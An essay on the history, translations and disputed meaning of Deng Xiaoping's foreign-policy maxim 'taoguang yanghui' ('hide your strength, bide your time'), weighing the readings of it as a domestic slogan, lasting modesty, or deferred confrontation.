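# Deng Xiaoping's "hide your strength, bide your time": postponing confrontation while power grows

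## The slogan and the crisis of 1989 to 1992

*Taoguang yanghui* (韬光养晦) is a four-character Chinese phrase that English speakers usually know as "hide your strength, bide your time". It is shorthand for the foreign policy guidance that Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader from 1978 until the early 1990s, gave the Communist Party as he retired, although scholars doubt that he used the four characters himself. Under this guidance, China kept a low profile abroad after 1989, tried to avoid quarrels with stronger states, and put most of its effort into economic growth. Chinese leaders kept citing the phrase for about twenty years. By the end of that period, the economy had grown many times over, and people inside and outside China were arguing about the guidance's original purpose.

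### The phrase and its longer versions

The first character, *tao*, means a bow case or scabbard and also, as a verb, to hide, according to the online dictionary HanyuGuide. *Guang* means light. *Yang* means to nourish or to raise, as one raises a child or a crop. *Hui* means darkness or obscurity, and is also an old name for the last day of the lunar month, when the moon is not visible. Together, the characters mean roughly "sheathe the light, nourish the dark"; *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy with Xi Jinping's Politics in Command* (2025) translates them as "hide brightness, nourish obscurity". The phrase originally described a person, typically a talented one who hid their ability and withdrew from public life. It was not in common use before it entered diplomacy, and many Chinese readers first met it there.

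None of the four characters in *韬光养晦* means "time" or "wait", but dictionaries often add the idea. An online glossary of Buddhist writing gives the literal sense as covering light and nurturing in the dark, then translates the whole phrase as concealing one's strengths and biding one's time. The US Defense Department used "hide our capabilities and bide our time" in its first public report on Chinese military power, in 2002. Chinese translators have often preferred "keep a low profile". Commentators in English, including Kelly in *China and the Rules-based order*, shorten the maxim to "hiding and biding". The choice of a fair translation has been a diplomatic grievance for years.

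Chinese officials and scholars usually quote the phrase as one item in a list of four-character maxims, which varies in length. Jiang Zemin, Deng's successor, gave Chinese diplomats a 20-character version in the late 1990s. Xiong Guangkai, a retired general and former deputy chief of staff of the Chinese army, discusses the 24-character version in the Pentagon's 2002 report (Xiong (2010), in *西方对中国韬光养晦一词翻译不准确*, or "Western translations of *taoguang yanghui* are inaccurate"). Global Times' *Context, not history, matters for Deng's famous phrase* gives a different 24-character version, from Zhao Qizheng, a former head of the Chinese government's information office. The Tokyo political scientist Takahara Akio sets out the longest version, with 28 characters (Takahara (2011), in *中国の外交方針の変遷*, or "Changes in China's diplomatic line").

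| Maxim | Rough meaning | 20 (Jiang) | 24 (Xiong) | 24 (Global Times) | 28 (Takahara) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *lengjing guancha* | observe calmly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *wenzhu zhenjiao* | hold one's ground | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *chenzhuo yingfu* | respond with composure | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *taoguang yanghui* | the phrase in dispute | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *shanyu shouzhuo* | be good at seeming unclever | no | no | yes | yes |
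| *juebu dangtou* | never take the lead | no | yes | yes | yes |
| *yousuo zuowei* | get something accomplished | yes | yes | no | yes |

The last row matters most because *yousuo zuowei* is the list's only instruction for diplomats to act where they usefully can, and the rest is advice to hold back. Much of the later argument in China over how active its diplomacy should be was about how much weight to give this phrase.

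### China's position after Tiananmen

In the spring of 1989 students occupied Tiananmen Square in central Beijing, and large crowds joined them in calling for political reform and an end to corruption. On the night of 3 to 4 June the army cleared the square and the streets leading to it, killing at least several hundred people and possibly many more. The Party removed its general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, who had opposed martial law. Western governments cut off arms sales and high-level contacts, and the Group of Seven large industrial democracies condemned China at its Paris summit in July.

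Deng saw the sanctions as part of a long history of foreign insults to China. In April 1990 he told a Thai businessman that news of the sanctions had immediately reminded him of 1900, when the armies of eight foreign powers invaded China. Six of the seven countries at the summit had taken part in that invasion. The remark appears in *Selected Works of Deng Xiaoping, Volume III* (Deng, 1994), an official collection of his talks whose text he approved himself. But he did not want a break in relations. When President George H. W. Bush sent his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, to Beijing in December 1989, Deng told him that China could not be a threat to the United States and that both sides should make concessions. In July 1990 he told Pierre Trudeau, the former Canadian prime minister, that the sanctions had hurt growth only a little and were already fading.

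Meanwhile, communist governments in Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Romania fell from power between the summer and the end of 1989. In November, Deng complained to the former Tanzanian president Julius Nyerere that one Cold War had ended but two more had begun, one against poor countries and one against socialism. He feared "peaceful evolution", the Party's term for a Western effort to turn socialist states capitalist without using force.

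Two more shocks came in 1991. In January and February, an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in six weeks. The coalition used precision weapons that China did not have, and the Iraqi army's equipment resembled China's. In December, the Soviet Union dissolved, leaving the United States without an equal. The collapse also removed Washington's main strategic reason to put up with the Chinese government, which it had courted since the early 1970s largely as a counterweight to Moscow.

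China was also poor. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for China* (2025), a table of World Bank data, gives China's output in 1990 as $361.6 billion at current exchange rates. American output that year was about $6 trillion, so China's economy was roughly 6 percent the size of its rival's. For 2025, the International Monetary Fund's projections, which StatisticsTimes' *China GDP* (2026) compiles, give China $19.4 trillion, about 63 percent of the American total. Exchange rates understate what a poorer country's money buys at home. Measured by purchasing power, which applies one set of prices to both countries, China's economy is already the larger: CEPR, a Washington think tank, cites World Bank figures for 2025 of $41.2 trillion for China and $30.8 trillion for the United States. (A purchasing-power comparison would narrow the 1990 gap too.)

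### The fight over market reform

The Party was divided over how to make China less poor. Deng had spent the 1980s bringing in markets and foreign investment, and the Center for Strategic Translation, which translates and annotates Party documents, describes two groups of critics. The "left", which in Chinese politics means the defenders of orthodox Marxism, feared that the reforms would undermine the Party's authority. The "right" wanted to change the political system as well. In 1987 Zhao Ziyang had offered both groups a formula. It held that China was in the "initial stage of socialism", too poor to do without markets, and that economic development would have to stay at the centre of Party work until about 2050.

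Zhao's fall in 1989 sidelined the formula for several years. It also strengthened the left, which could now blame the protests on the reforms. Deng's talks from the following years suggest he was not sure of winning. In December 1990 he told the leadership that planning and markets both had a place under socialism. In early 1991 he told officials in Shanghai that it was not enough for him alone to speak up for reform. In January and February 1992, aged 87 and holding no office, he toured Shenzhen and other southern boom towns and told local officials to be bolder and stop moving like women with bound feet. He argued that the Party could not have survived June 1989 without the rise in living standards that reform had brought. The Party congress that October adopted a "socialist market economy" as its goal.

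This quarrel mattered for foreign policy because Deng's programme depended on capital, technology and customers from the West and Japan, which had just imposed sanctions. A long confrontation with them would have cut these off and given the left its best argument for closing China's economy to the outside again.

### What Deng advised, and who inherited it

Deng gave the talk behind the first three maxims on 4 September 1989, three months after the killings. He spent most of it on his wish to retire, discussing when to do it, how simple the ceremony should be, and who should take over the army. Near the end he summed up his view of the world in three instructions: observe the situation coolly, hold our ground, and act calmly. He told his successors not to be impatient and to get on quietly with practical work.

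In the same talk, Deng warned that any show of weakness would make other countries more aggressive, and said that China must keep its reputation for not being afraid. He also told his colleagues to stay on friendly terms with the developed countries and not to condemn others without good reason.

On 24 December 1990, Deng gave the advice against taking the lead. Some developing countries wanted China to head the Third World now that the Soviet Union was failing, and he flatly refused. He said China could not sustain the role, was not strong enough for it, and would lose its freedom to choose its own course. He added almost at once that China could not simply do nothing in world affairs, the idea that *yousuo zuowei* expresses. In March 1990, he had told the leadership that economic growth of 4 or 5 percent a year would be too slow if it lasted, and that with adequate growth the country would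 stand firm whatever happened abroad.

The guidance was to stay calm, hold the position, avoid taking the lead, and develop the economy. It was partly a continuation of Deng's line in the 1980s, which, as Takahara points out, was to make no alliances, claim no hegemony and avoid standing out. Deng had taken that line because, unlike Mao Zedong, the founder of the People's Republic, he judged that China could count on avoiding another world war and should use the peace to catch up. The crisis of 1989 turned this general preference into something closer to a plan for survival.

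Deng gave up his last Party post in November 1989 and died in February 1997. Jiang Zemin was the Party's general secretary from June 1989 to November 2002, Hu Jintao held the post until November 2012, and Xi Jinping has held it since. The three have not had equal authority. The Party reserves the title of "core" for a leader whose standing goes beyond his formal office. In the September 1989 talk, Deng asked his colleagues to treat Jiang as the core. Hu never received the title, as the Center for Strategic Translation notes, while Xi got it about four years into his tenure.

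### Hiding, biding and three readings

The English version of the slogan describes a kind of deferral, which means postponing a confrontation or a final settlement because one expects to be stronger later. A state hides its strength by concealing its capabilities, or its plans for them, from rivals, and bides its time by leaving a dispute alone until a better moment, whether or not anyone can see it growing stronger.

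A state can hide its strength or bide its time without doing both. A general who secretly masses troops for an attack next week is hiding his strength but hardly biding his time. A government that publishes its growth targets and leaves its border disputes for the next generation is biding its time openly. Deng was often quite open about where China was going. In the April 1990 conversation with the Thai businessman, he said that China was already a political power and would soon be an economic one too. The difference also matters to a rival because good intelligence can uncover hidden strength but does little against biding, since a country can know exactly how fast its opponent is growing and still face a stronger opponent in twenty years.

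A quiet policy is one of deferral only if the state is putting something off because it expects to be stronger later. The dispute is over whether this was true of China. Xiong and other Chinese officials hold that *taoguang yanghui* expresses a habit of modesty that China means to keep however strong it becomes. Many Western strategists read it as a plan to avoid confrontation only until China had the power to prevail. Some scholars see it as a domestic slogan that Chinese leaders created to restrain hardliners who wanted to confront the West and roll back reform.

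## The case that the slogan was made to restrain hardliners at home

The reading of *taoguang yanghui* as a domestic slogan comes mainly from two scholars writing in Japanese. Li Yanming set it out in a 2017 book chapter, and Yamazaki Amane (2018), in *中国外交における「韜光養晦」の再検討* ("Re-examining *taoguang yanghui* in Chinese diplomacy"), reached much the same conclusion from partly different documents. On their account, the phrase became prominent only from 1996, when China's Foreign Ministry and a Party theorist named Zheng Bijian began to promote it as Deng's teaching in order to restrain hardliners, above all in the army. Yamazaki adds that the phrase was never China's official foreign policy. If they are right, much of the argument over what Deng was secretly planning concerns a phrase that other people publicised for their own reasons, six years after he retired.

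### Deng's words on record

Most accounts trace the phrase to Deng's talk of 4 September 1989, but that talk contains only related maxims about staying calm and holding one's ground. Yamazaki found that *taoguang yanghui* is also missing from the rest of Deng's *Selected Works*, the official collection of his talks, whose Chinese edition came out in October 1993. Zheng Bijian, who helped compile the collection, was soon promoting the phrase as Deng's.

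The same book does contain *yousuo zuowei*, in the talk of December 1990. Officials later joined the two phrases into an eight-character slogan and credited all of it to Deng, but Yamazaki found no publication in which Deng uses them together.

The idea is much easier to find in Deng's talks than the phrase is. Zhang Qingmin, a professor at Peking University, quotes a passage from Deng in *「韜光養晦、有所作為」政策の含意とその意義* ("The meaning and significance of the *taoguang yanghui, yousuo zuowei* policy", 2009). Deng said that if China had modernised by the middle of the twenty-first century, that would be a success for socialism, but the Chinese should not boast about it, and the more the country developed, the more modest it should be. Zhang thinks the slogan is faithful to what Deng meant, but concedes that nobody has published evidence of when, or in what circumstances, Deng said it.

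The chronicle of Deng's life that the Party's documents office published in 2004 seems to be the only official publication that quotes him using the phrase. In its entry for April 1992, he says that China must keep working in a *taoguang yanghui* way for some more years before it can become a sizeable political force, and that its words will then carry more weight in the world.

The chronicle's April date puts this remark after the southern tour, although some accounts, including Yamazaki's, place it during the tour. Schier (1992), in *Deng Xiaopings letzte Entscheidungsschlacht um Chinas Zukunft* ("Deng Xiaoping's last decisive battle for China's future"), dates the tour from 18 January to 21 February, so it ended more than a month before April. The simplest explanation is that the chronicle records a separate conversation, which later writers attached to the tour, the most famous thing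 Deng did that year.

The wording is a problem for the domestic reading. Deng says that China should work this way for a limited period and will gain influence at the end of it, and he does not mention hardliners. Li and Yamazaki can reply that their argument is about who turned the phrase into a slogan, and that one passing remark did not do that. They could also point out that the phrase was already famous when the chronicle appeared, so its editors knew which sentence readers would look for. Still, if the entry is genuine, Deng used the phrase at least once to talk about waiting.

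### Traces from before 1995

People were also attributing the phrase to Deng or the Party leadership well before the Foreign Ministry began using it publicly. Yamazaki collects the following cases.

| Date | Who used or reported the phrase | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About the end of 1989 | A Foreign Ministry report on the year, quoting a 24-character policy of Deng's, according to the former diplomat Chen Youwei | Yamazaki could not obtain the report |
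| May 1991 | A writer at the Party school in the city of Wuhan | Credits the Party centre with the policy |
| May 1991 | A magazine article that mentions Deng using the phrase | Gives no details |
| June 1991 | Zheng Bijian, at a symposium | The text comes from a collection published in 2005 |
| July 1991 | Jiang Zemin, in a speech | Rests on later testimony; Jiang's selected works omit the speech |
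| September 1991 | *The New York Times*, in a brief report that Deng had used it | Second-hand |
| November 1991 | The Hong Kong magazine *Mirror*, which dates Deng's remarks to early that year | Second-hand |
| First half of 1992 | A Propaganda Department instruction to the press, which the Japanese scholar Nishikura Kazuyoshi reports having obtained | Known through Nishikura's account |

The two articles from May 1991 are the best evidence because they were published at the time and written by people far from the centre of power. A writer at a city Party school is unlikely to have described a policy of the central leadership without having seen a document or received a briefing. Yamazaki accepts that a notice of some kind may have gone out around then. The version in *Mirror* also matches, maxim for maxim, the 24-character list that Global Times later took from Zhao Qizheng. So a fairly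 settled text existed four years before the ministry began its campaign, and the strongest form of the thesis, that the ministry and Zheng invented the phrase, is very unlikely to be true.

Wang Jisi, a well-known Chinese scholar of international relations, offers an explanation that fits these traces. He says Deng meant the advice for senior Party officials, and that only a few policymakers and specialists knew of it at first because it was so easy to misunderstand. He dates its general use in China to about 1996. If he is right, officials in the mid-1990s released a phrase previously kept to insiders.

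The same evidence refutes the common claim that Jiang Zemin coined the phrase. The earliest use attributed to him is the uncertain one of July 1991, two months after the two articles appeared. In his selected works, the phrase appears only in an August 1998 speech to Chinese ambassadors, by which time it was widespread in the ministry's publications. Jiang did help to spread it, and he gave it the authority of his office.

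### The symposium of December 1995

Qian Qichen is the central figure in the phrase's public use. He was foreign minister from 1988 to 1998 and also a vice premier from 1993, according to *Qian Qichen*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He wrote the entry on diplomacy for a large dictionary of Deng's thought that a Shanghai publisher released in December 1994. In it, he listed seven maxims that Deng had supposedly given China when eastern Europe and the Soviet Union were collapsing. The list included making friends widely, never taking the lead, seizing opportunities and *yousuo zuowei*, but not *taoguang yanghui*.

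A year later, the ministry held a symposium on Deng's diplomatic thought. Jiang gave the principal speech, according to *A busy week of diplomacy* (Chen 1995), a report in a Hong Kong magazine. Qian again listed Deng's advice from the end of the Cold War, now cut to five maxims and twenty characters, with *taoguang yanghui* fourth. Tian Zengpei, a vice foreign minister, gave the same list. Zheng Bijian went further and praised *taoguang yanghui, yousuo zuowei* as a brilliant strategic policy. Yamazaki and Zhang both treat Qian's speech as the closest thing to an authoritative source for the phrase.

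Zheng's presence matters because few people in China were in a position to contradict him when he told a room of diplomats that a phrase expressed Deng's thinking. He had been secretary to Hu Yaobang, the reformist Party leader of the 1980s, and had written speeches for both Deng and Jiang, including the talks of Deng's southern tour. According to one story, Deng refused to accept drafts by anyone else. Zheng was also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department from 1992 to 1997.

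The speeches came out in 1996 in the journal of the ministry's college and in a book from the ministry's publishing house. That December, Zheng's superior Ding Guangen, the head of the Propaganda Department, told a conference that Deng had put the policy forward when China faced Western sanctions. Over the next few years, the ministry's Party committee, two more vice ministers and a diplomatic dictionary edited by the next foreign minister all credited the policy to Deng too. Several of them changed the list, and one vice minister expanded it to 32 characters in *People's Daily*. Yamazaki takes these changes as a sign that officials cared more about attributing the policy to Deng than about what he had said.

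Yamazaki takes the difference between Qian's two lists as a sign that the phrase suddenly appeared, but Wang's account suggests that Qian may have already known it in 1994 and left it out because it was still for insiders. That restriction cannot have been very strict, though, since Qu Xing, a professor at the ministry's college, published an article that same year using the full eight-character slogan. Yamazaki could find no earlier example in China's main database of academic journals. Whatever his reason for the omission, Qian had decided by the end of 1995 that the phrase was worth saying in public.

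### Why the ministry wanted Deng's name

In the mid-1990s the Chinese Foreign Ministry had to make many concessions. It was negotiating entry to the World Trade Organization, which meant giving way to American demands. It needed to repair relations with the United States and Japan, which were tightening their alliance. It also had to calm neighbours who had started to talk about a "China threat" because of Beijing's behaviour in the South China Sea and towards Taiwan.

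At home, however, nationalist feeling was rising and the army wanted firmer policies. The foreign ministry and the army had already clashed in 1992 over how a new law on territorial waters should treat the Senkaku islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 widened the split. A well-placed Chinese researcher told the Japanese political scientist Okabe Tatsumi that moderates and hardliners were fighting over foreign policy as Deng's health failed, and that this was why China preached peaceful coexistence while making shows of force.

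Qian was not especially strong in this fight. Suettinger, in *Of Successors, Memories, and Guidance*, notes that he got much of the credit for bringing China out of its isolation after 1989 but lacked the political clout of Zhou Enlai and Chen Yi, the foreign ministers of the 1950s and 1960s. Deng had more prestige than anyone else alive in China, including with the army. If the ministry could show that it was following Deng's instructions, a general who called it weak would be criticising Deng and not merely Qian.

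Yamazaki thinks the phrase appealed to people in large part because it was vague. It doesn't specify a policy on any particular tariff or island, so diplomats could cite it to support nearly any compromise. It also condenses the point of the longer lists into four characters. On its own it sounded passive, which would have made it easy for hardliners to attack. Pairing it with *yousuo zuowei* let the ministry reply that Deng had told China to act as well as to lie low. Li Zhaoxing, a later foreign minister, insisted that nobody should stress one half without the other.

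The ministry's conduct in 1996 fits this account. In July, Qian presented a "new security concept" to the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue among Asian and Pacific states. Most foreigners took it as a criticism of American alliances, but Yamazaki argues that it was also partly a move against the army's hardliners. From mid-1996, China became noticeably keener on regional organisations and friendly "partnerships" with other states. A ministry moving in that direction would have found a cautious saying of Deng's very useful.

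*The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation* (2000) puts the climax of the crisis in March 1996, when China held military exercises and missile tests near Taiwan and the United States sent two carrier battle groups. Qian gave his speech three months earlier, in the middle of the quarrel, so the timing does not quite fit the simple account in which the ministry invoked Deng after the crisis had shown how dangerous the hardliners were. If Qian hoped to restrain the army, he did not succeed that winter. The printed speeches, which came out as tension was rising and then easing, fit Yamazaki's account better than the speech itself does.

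The 1996 bestseller *China Can Say No*, which became famous abroad as a sign of angry Chinese nationalism, includes *taoguang yanghui* in a set of maxims printed beside Deng's name on its back cover. If the phrase was meant to restrain nationalists, it is odd that they put it on their own book. Presumably they saw it as a promise that China would one day no longer have to be so polite.

### Where leaders used the phrase

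After 1996, China's top leaders used the phrase mostly in front of diplomats. Jiang used it in a 1998 speech, and Yamazaki finds three uses in Hu Jintao's selected works: at a meeting with envoys in August 2003, at a central conference on foreign affairs in August 2006, and at the ambassadors' conference of July 2009, where Hu adjusted the wording. Wu Jianmin, a retired ambassador, reported that Premier Wen Jiabao also used it at the 2004 ambassadors' conference.

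The phrase is missing from texts where a founding principle would normally appear. Jiang left it out of his eulogy for Deng in February 1997, and Hu left it out of his speech on the centenary of Deng's birth in 2004. Yamazaki did not find it in the documents of Party congresses or of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. It is also absent from every edition of the Foreign Ministry's yearbook from 1987 to 2016. Yamazaki concludes that leaders used it to show support for the diplomats, and that the rest of the system never accepted it as binding.

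The 2006 conference is the awkward case because its audience extended well beyond diplomats. Every member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body, attended, along with officials from across the Party and government, and its purpose was to settle a single strategy for all of China's foreign relations. Yamazaki answers that Dai Bingguo, whose office spent about six months preparing the conference, was also in practice the head of the Foreign Ministry. That may explain how the phrase got into Hu's speech, but Hu still chose to say it to the whole leadership, which made it more than one ministry's talking point.

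Xinhua, the state news agency, left the phrase out of its report on the 2006 conference, although the conference's internal documents contained it. The same happened in 2009, according to China Brief's *China’s 11th Ambassadorial Conference Signals Continuity and Change in Foreign Policy*, which draws on interviews with Chinese officials and scholars that autumn. The Party confirmed Hu's remarks only in 2016, when it published his selected works after he had left office.

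China Brief offers two explanations for leaving the phrase out, and Yamazaki accepts both. Chinese leaders did not want to encourage the Western reading of the phrase, which they thought mistaken. They also worried about readers at home, many of whom thought keeping a low profile was no longer good enough for a country as strong as China. Chinese scholars told the interviewer that the omission limited the pressure on the leadership to act more aggressively.

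The second explanation supports the domestic reading, since it involves Chinese leaders managing their own nationalists. It also shows a change from 1996, when officials publicised Deng's name to protect a cautious policy. By 2006, the policy was safer if they kept quiet about it. Leaders could still use the slogan to discipline officials in private, but it was no longer much use for winning over the public.

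The interviews also count against another part of Yamazaki's case. Chinese sources told China Brief that the phrase still came up regularly in internal discussions and that there was a consensus to keep it for the foreseeable future. They also described a heated dispute over Hu's 2009 change to the wording, which added little more than one word. Officials do not usually fight over the wording of a slogan they consider empty. Yamazaki is right that China never formally published *taoguang yanghui* as its policy, but officials plainly treated it as guidance.

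### The evidence for the motive

Yamazaki acknowledges that the case is circumstantial and relies on inference and secondary sources, because the Party's internal papers are closed. The evidence about the slogan's promotion is strong, since the speeches and their dates are in print, but the evidence about motive is much weaker. Nobody has produced a memo or memoir in which Qian, Zheng or anyone else explains that they picked the phrase to hold back the army. Yamazaki shows that the ministry had a reason and the means to do so, and that the phrase would have helped defend its later policy.

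Other motives would have produced much the same evidence. In December 1995 Deng was 91 and dying, and the Party was turning his remarks into doctrine. The *Selected Works* had come out in 1993 and the dictionary of his thought in 1994, so a symposium on his diplomacy was an obvious next step, with or without a fight against hardliners. Such an exercise needs short, quotable maxims, and a ministry might well have chosen this one because it was memorable.

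One logical argument for a domestic audience is that a government trying to hide its strength should not announce that it is doing so. Zhang observes that such a strategy stops working once its author states it openly, and Yamazaki asks why officials would have spread the phrase from 1996 if they had wanted concealment. They were most likely talking to other Chinese people and gave little thought to foreign readers, although the Pentagon was quoting the phrase in its reports in 2002.

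But even if the motive was entirely domestic, the content of the message still needs explaining. The ministry had to persuade people who wanted China to use its power, and telling them that China should be modest for ever would have been hopeless. It would have been far easier to tell them that the country was still too weak and that its time would come, which is close to what Deng says in the chronicle entry of April 1992. A slogan meant to restrain hardliners could therefore also have been a sincere promise that China would use its power later.

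## The case that it means lasting modesty

Chinese officials deny that *taoguang yanghui* contains any promise to use power later. They treat the modesty it recommends as a virtue that a person or country should keep after succeeding, and connect it with a pledge never to seek hegemony, which in Chinese diplomacy means dominating and bullying other states. They made this case most fully in 2010 and 2011, around the time China overtook Japan as the world's second-largest economy and foreigners were asking how long the modesty would last.

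### A virtue in good times and bad

Yang (2011), in *Diplomatic words of wisdom*, argues from the history of the words. A sixth-century prince, Xiao Tong, used *taoguang* to describe sages who withdrew from public life. Writers of the Song dynasty (960–1279) used *yanghui* to describe people who cultivated themselves to achieve something. Yang, a retired diplomat, says that both terms came to describe calm, careful planning and hard work without display, and had nothing to do with revenge. People can behave like that in victory as well as in defeat. Some Chinese were saying that the country was no longer weak and could stop lying low, and Yang replies that the advice also applies when things are going well.

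Zhu Weilie, a Shanghai professor of Middle East studies, gives the argument a philosophical basis in *On Diplomatic Strategy of "Keeping a Low Profile and Taking a Proactive Role When Feasible"* (2010). He connects the phrase with the Confucian doctrine of the mean, which treats avoiding excess as the highest virtue, and finds similar ideas in Buddhism, Aristotle and the Quran. He suggests that China offer *taoguang yanghui* to other countries as a model. If it is a virtue of this kind, a country needs it more as it grows, because it has more power to misuse. Deng's remark that the Chinese should become more modest the more they developed fits this view very well and is the best support for it in his published talks.

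Zhu's own examples are less reassuring. He separates a passive sense of the phrase, hiding to escape danger or fame, from an active sense, which he thinks Deng meant. He illustrates the active sense with an old image of fine jade that lies buried in mud and becomes a useful vessel once it comes out. In this image the hiding is temporary, though it isn't preparation for revenge.

### Xiong's complaint about the English

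Xiong Guangkai blamed bad translation for much of the misunderstanding of Deng's phrase. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on the Military Power of the People's Republic of China* (2002) printed it as "hide our capabilities and bide our time", with added emphasis. Xiong counted six more annual reports that used the same translation, from 2003 to 2007 and in 2009. He objected that the wording made a lasting policy look like a temporary trick. On a visit to the United States in 2006, he told the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger that the translation was wrong and could lead the two countries to misjudge each other.

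Xiong was an awkward person to make this case because he had run Chinese military intelligence. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy carried an American press item about his article, and the item's headline was *Spy chief on Chinese threat*.

The Pentagon's interpretation was milder than some of the English versions Xiong quotes, such as "hide one's ambitions and disguise its claws". The Pentagon took the maxim to show that China wanted to play down its ambitions and had a long-term plan to build up national power, so that it would have more options later. It did not mention revenge, but its next paragraph was about Chinese "denial and deception", and Zhu complains that the Pentagon had presented the phrase as a means of deceiving other countries.

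The translation is older than these Pentagon reports. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *The Military Power of the People's Republic of China* (2005), which has "capacities" instead of "capabilities", cites an American government translation of the November 1991 article in *Mirror*, the Hong Kong magazine. "Hide and bide" therefore seems to come from a translator working on that article, eleven years before the first report.

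Xiong prefers to cite the *Cihai*, a standard Chinese dictionary and encyclopedia. Its sixth edition, published in September 2009, was the first to include *taoguang yanghui*, which it defines as hiding one's talents and not letting them show. Xiong points out that this definition includes no hidden plot or later comeback. But it does support half of the Pentagon's English translation, because "hide our capabilities" is a reasonable translation of hiding one's talents. The dispute is therefore over "bide our time".

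Xiong reports evidence against his own view on that point. He blames Chinese publishers as well as Western prejudice, because two books from Beijing had included the idea of waiting. One, a Chinese–English dictionary, used nearly the same wording as the Pentagon. The other, a bilingual book of everyday Chinese wisdom, explained the phrase in Chinese as hiding one's abilities until the right opportunity comes.

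| English version | Who used it | Includes waiting? |
|---|---|---|
| "hide our capabilities and bide our time" | Pentagon, 2002 | yes |
| "hide our capacities and bide our time" | Pentagon, 2005 | yes |
| "hide one's capabilities and bide one's time" | *New Century Chinese–English Dictionary*, Beijing, 2006 | yes |
| "temporary retirement to bide one's time before going on the offensive" | Foreign Languages Press, Beijing, 2007 | yes |
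| "hiding its light" | Fareed Zakaria, American journalist, 2008 | no |
| "do not show off" | Chas Freeman, former American diplomat, 2008 | no |
| "keep a low profile" | Chinese government agencies | no |

The dictionary is weaker evidence than it looks because its compilers may have copied an English phrase already in circulation. The book of everyday wisdom is harder to dismiss because its Chinese explanation also includes the idea of waiting. Xiong says these writers misunderstood the idiom. They may have, but if educated Chinese writers and editors made the same mistake as the Pentagon, it is hard to attribute the mistake to hostility.

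The English translation spread so widely that even an article objecting to it used the same wording. Huang Youyi, the head of an international federation of translators, wrote in Global Times in 2011 that nobody could translate the phrase as "hide and bide" in a modern context. The same article gives Zhao Qizheng's list of Deng's maxims in English, and the list matches the Pentagon's 2005 version word for word, including "bide our time."

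### King Goujian and the vegetable garden

Xiong thinks the idea of waiting came from a different story. In the fifth century BC, the state of Wu defeated Yue and made Yue's king, Goujian, a servant. Goujian later slept on brushwood and tasted gall so he would not forget the humiliation, and when Yue was strong enough he destroyed Wu. The story has its own idiom, "sleeping on brushwood and tasting gall", and Xiong says people wrongly read the story's ending into *taoguang yanghui*. Zhu adds that Goujian wanted revenge and hegemony through war, while China wants peace and trade.

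This is a fair point about the idioms, but Chinese readers also have stories other than Goujian's in mind. Zhang retells one from *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, one of the most famous Chinese novels. The warlord Liu Bei, beaten and homeless, takes shelter with his rival Cao Cao and spends his days watering vegetables to seem unambitious. Cao Cao gradually stops suspecting him, and Liu Bei escapes and founds a kingdom. The narrator calls the gardening a *taohui* ruse, using a short form of the disputed phrase. According to Zhang, a senior figure in Chinese diplomacy once used this story to explain what the policy meant.

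The waiting sense has a Chinese literary source unrelated to the story of Goujian. Some Chinese scholars wanted to drop the phrase for this reason. Zhu cites Ye Zicheng, who argued in 2002 that it was best avoided because it reminded people of both Goujian and Liu Bei.

Huang accepts that some scholars find a ruse in the classical usage, but argues that the context in which Deng spoke matters more than any old book. This is the better defence, because words change and a politician can use an old phrase without meaning to invoke the story behind it. But it also makes Xiong's etymology and dictionary much less useful, because if context decides the meaning, neither they nor the novel can show whether Deng meant modesty or deceit.

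### Strategy, tactic or manner

Zhang looks at the context and concludes that *taoguang yanghui* was neither a strategy nor a tactic. He thinks a strategy needs a definite goal and a clear idea of whom to join and whom to oppose, as when Mao's China decided to "lean to one side", towards the Soviet Union. Deng's guidance had neither. Under it, diplomats were not to seek confrontation, make enemies, carry the socialist banner or take the lead. They were also to ignore ideological differences and keep some distance from other people's conflicts.

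In November 1990, China abstained when the United Nations Security Council voted on authorising force against Iraq, neither blocking the Americans nor supporting their war. Beijing condemned the American invasion of Panama in December 1989 but did not organise the kind of mass marches it had organised over Panama in the 1960s.

Zhang calls this a diplomatic posture and thinks it reflected Deng's character. Deng ran China without taking its highest formal posts and made only eight trips abroad after 1978. Zhang likes Freeman's "do not show off" for the same reason, and says Deng plainly did not mean "bide our time", which suggests striking back later.

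If Zhang is right, the phrase has no hidden second stage, which supports the official case. But a posture is easy to give up, and in 2008 Zhang already thought this one was becoming rare in Chinese diplomacy. He also says that keeping a low profile today is meant to accomplish more tomorrow, which is hard to distinguish from a mild form of biding one's time.

### Dai Bingguo's promise

The most senior official to defend the modest reading in public was Dai Bingguo, the state councillor whose office had prepared the 2006 foreign affairs conference. Dai (2010), in *Adhere to the Path of Peaceful Development*, answers the charge that China's peaceful language is a smokescreen until the country is strong enough. He says Deng was telling China to be modest and prudent, and not to lead others or expand. He promises that the policy of peaceful development will not change in 100 or even 1,000 years,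 and notes that the state and Party constitutions both oppose hegemony. He also repeats what Deng told the United Nations in 1974, that if China ever seeks hegemony, the people of the world should expose, oppose and overthrow it.

Governments rarely put a vow like this in their constitutions, and doing so gives critics something to quote. But China gave up nothing by inviting others to overthrow it if it became hegemonic, since countries able to do that would not need its permission. Dai also could not bind China's leaders in 2050, let alone in 3010.

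The promise also has a large exception. Dai says that no path of development should sacrifice China's "core interests", which include its sovereignty and territorial integrity, and that China will never commit itself to renouncing force over Taiwan. Chinese officials see no contradiction, because they regard Taiwan as Chinese territory and hegemony as something done to foreign countries, so the renunciation of hegemony offers people in Taiwan no protection.

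### What happens when weakness ends

The most serious objection is that Chinese leaders and scholars very often justified keeping a low profile by saying that China was weak, a reason that expires as China grows. Deng gave weakness as a reason for not leading the Third World, and in 1992 he called for only some more years of quiet work. Dai supports his case with China's poverty, giving its income per head as $3,800, about 104th in the world. Zhang reports that even the standard Chinese argument for treating the guidance as long-term was that the balance between China's needs and its abilities had not fundamentally changed since Deng's day. Someone who accepts that argument should drop the guidance once the balance changes.

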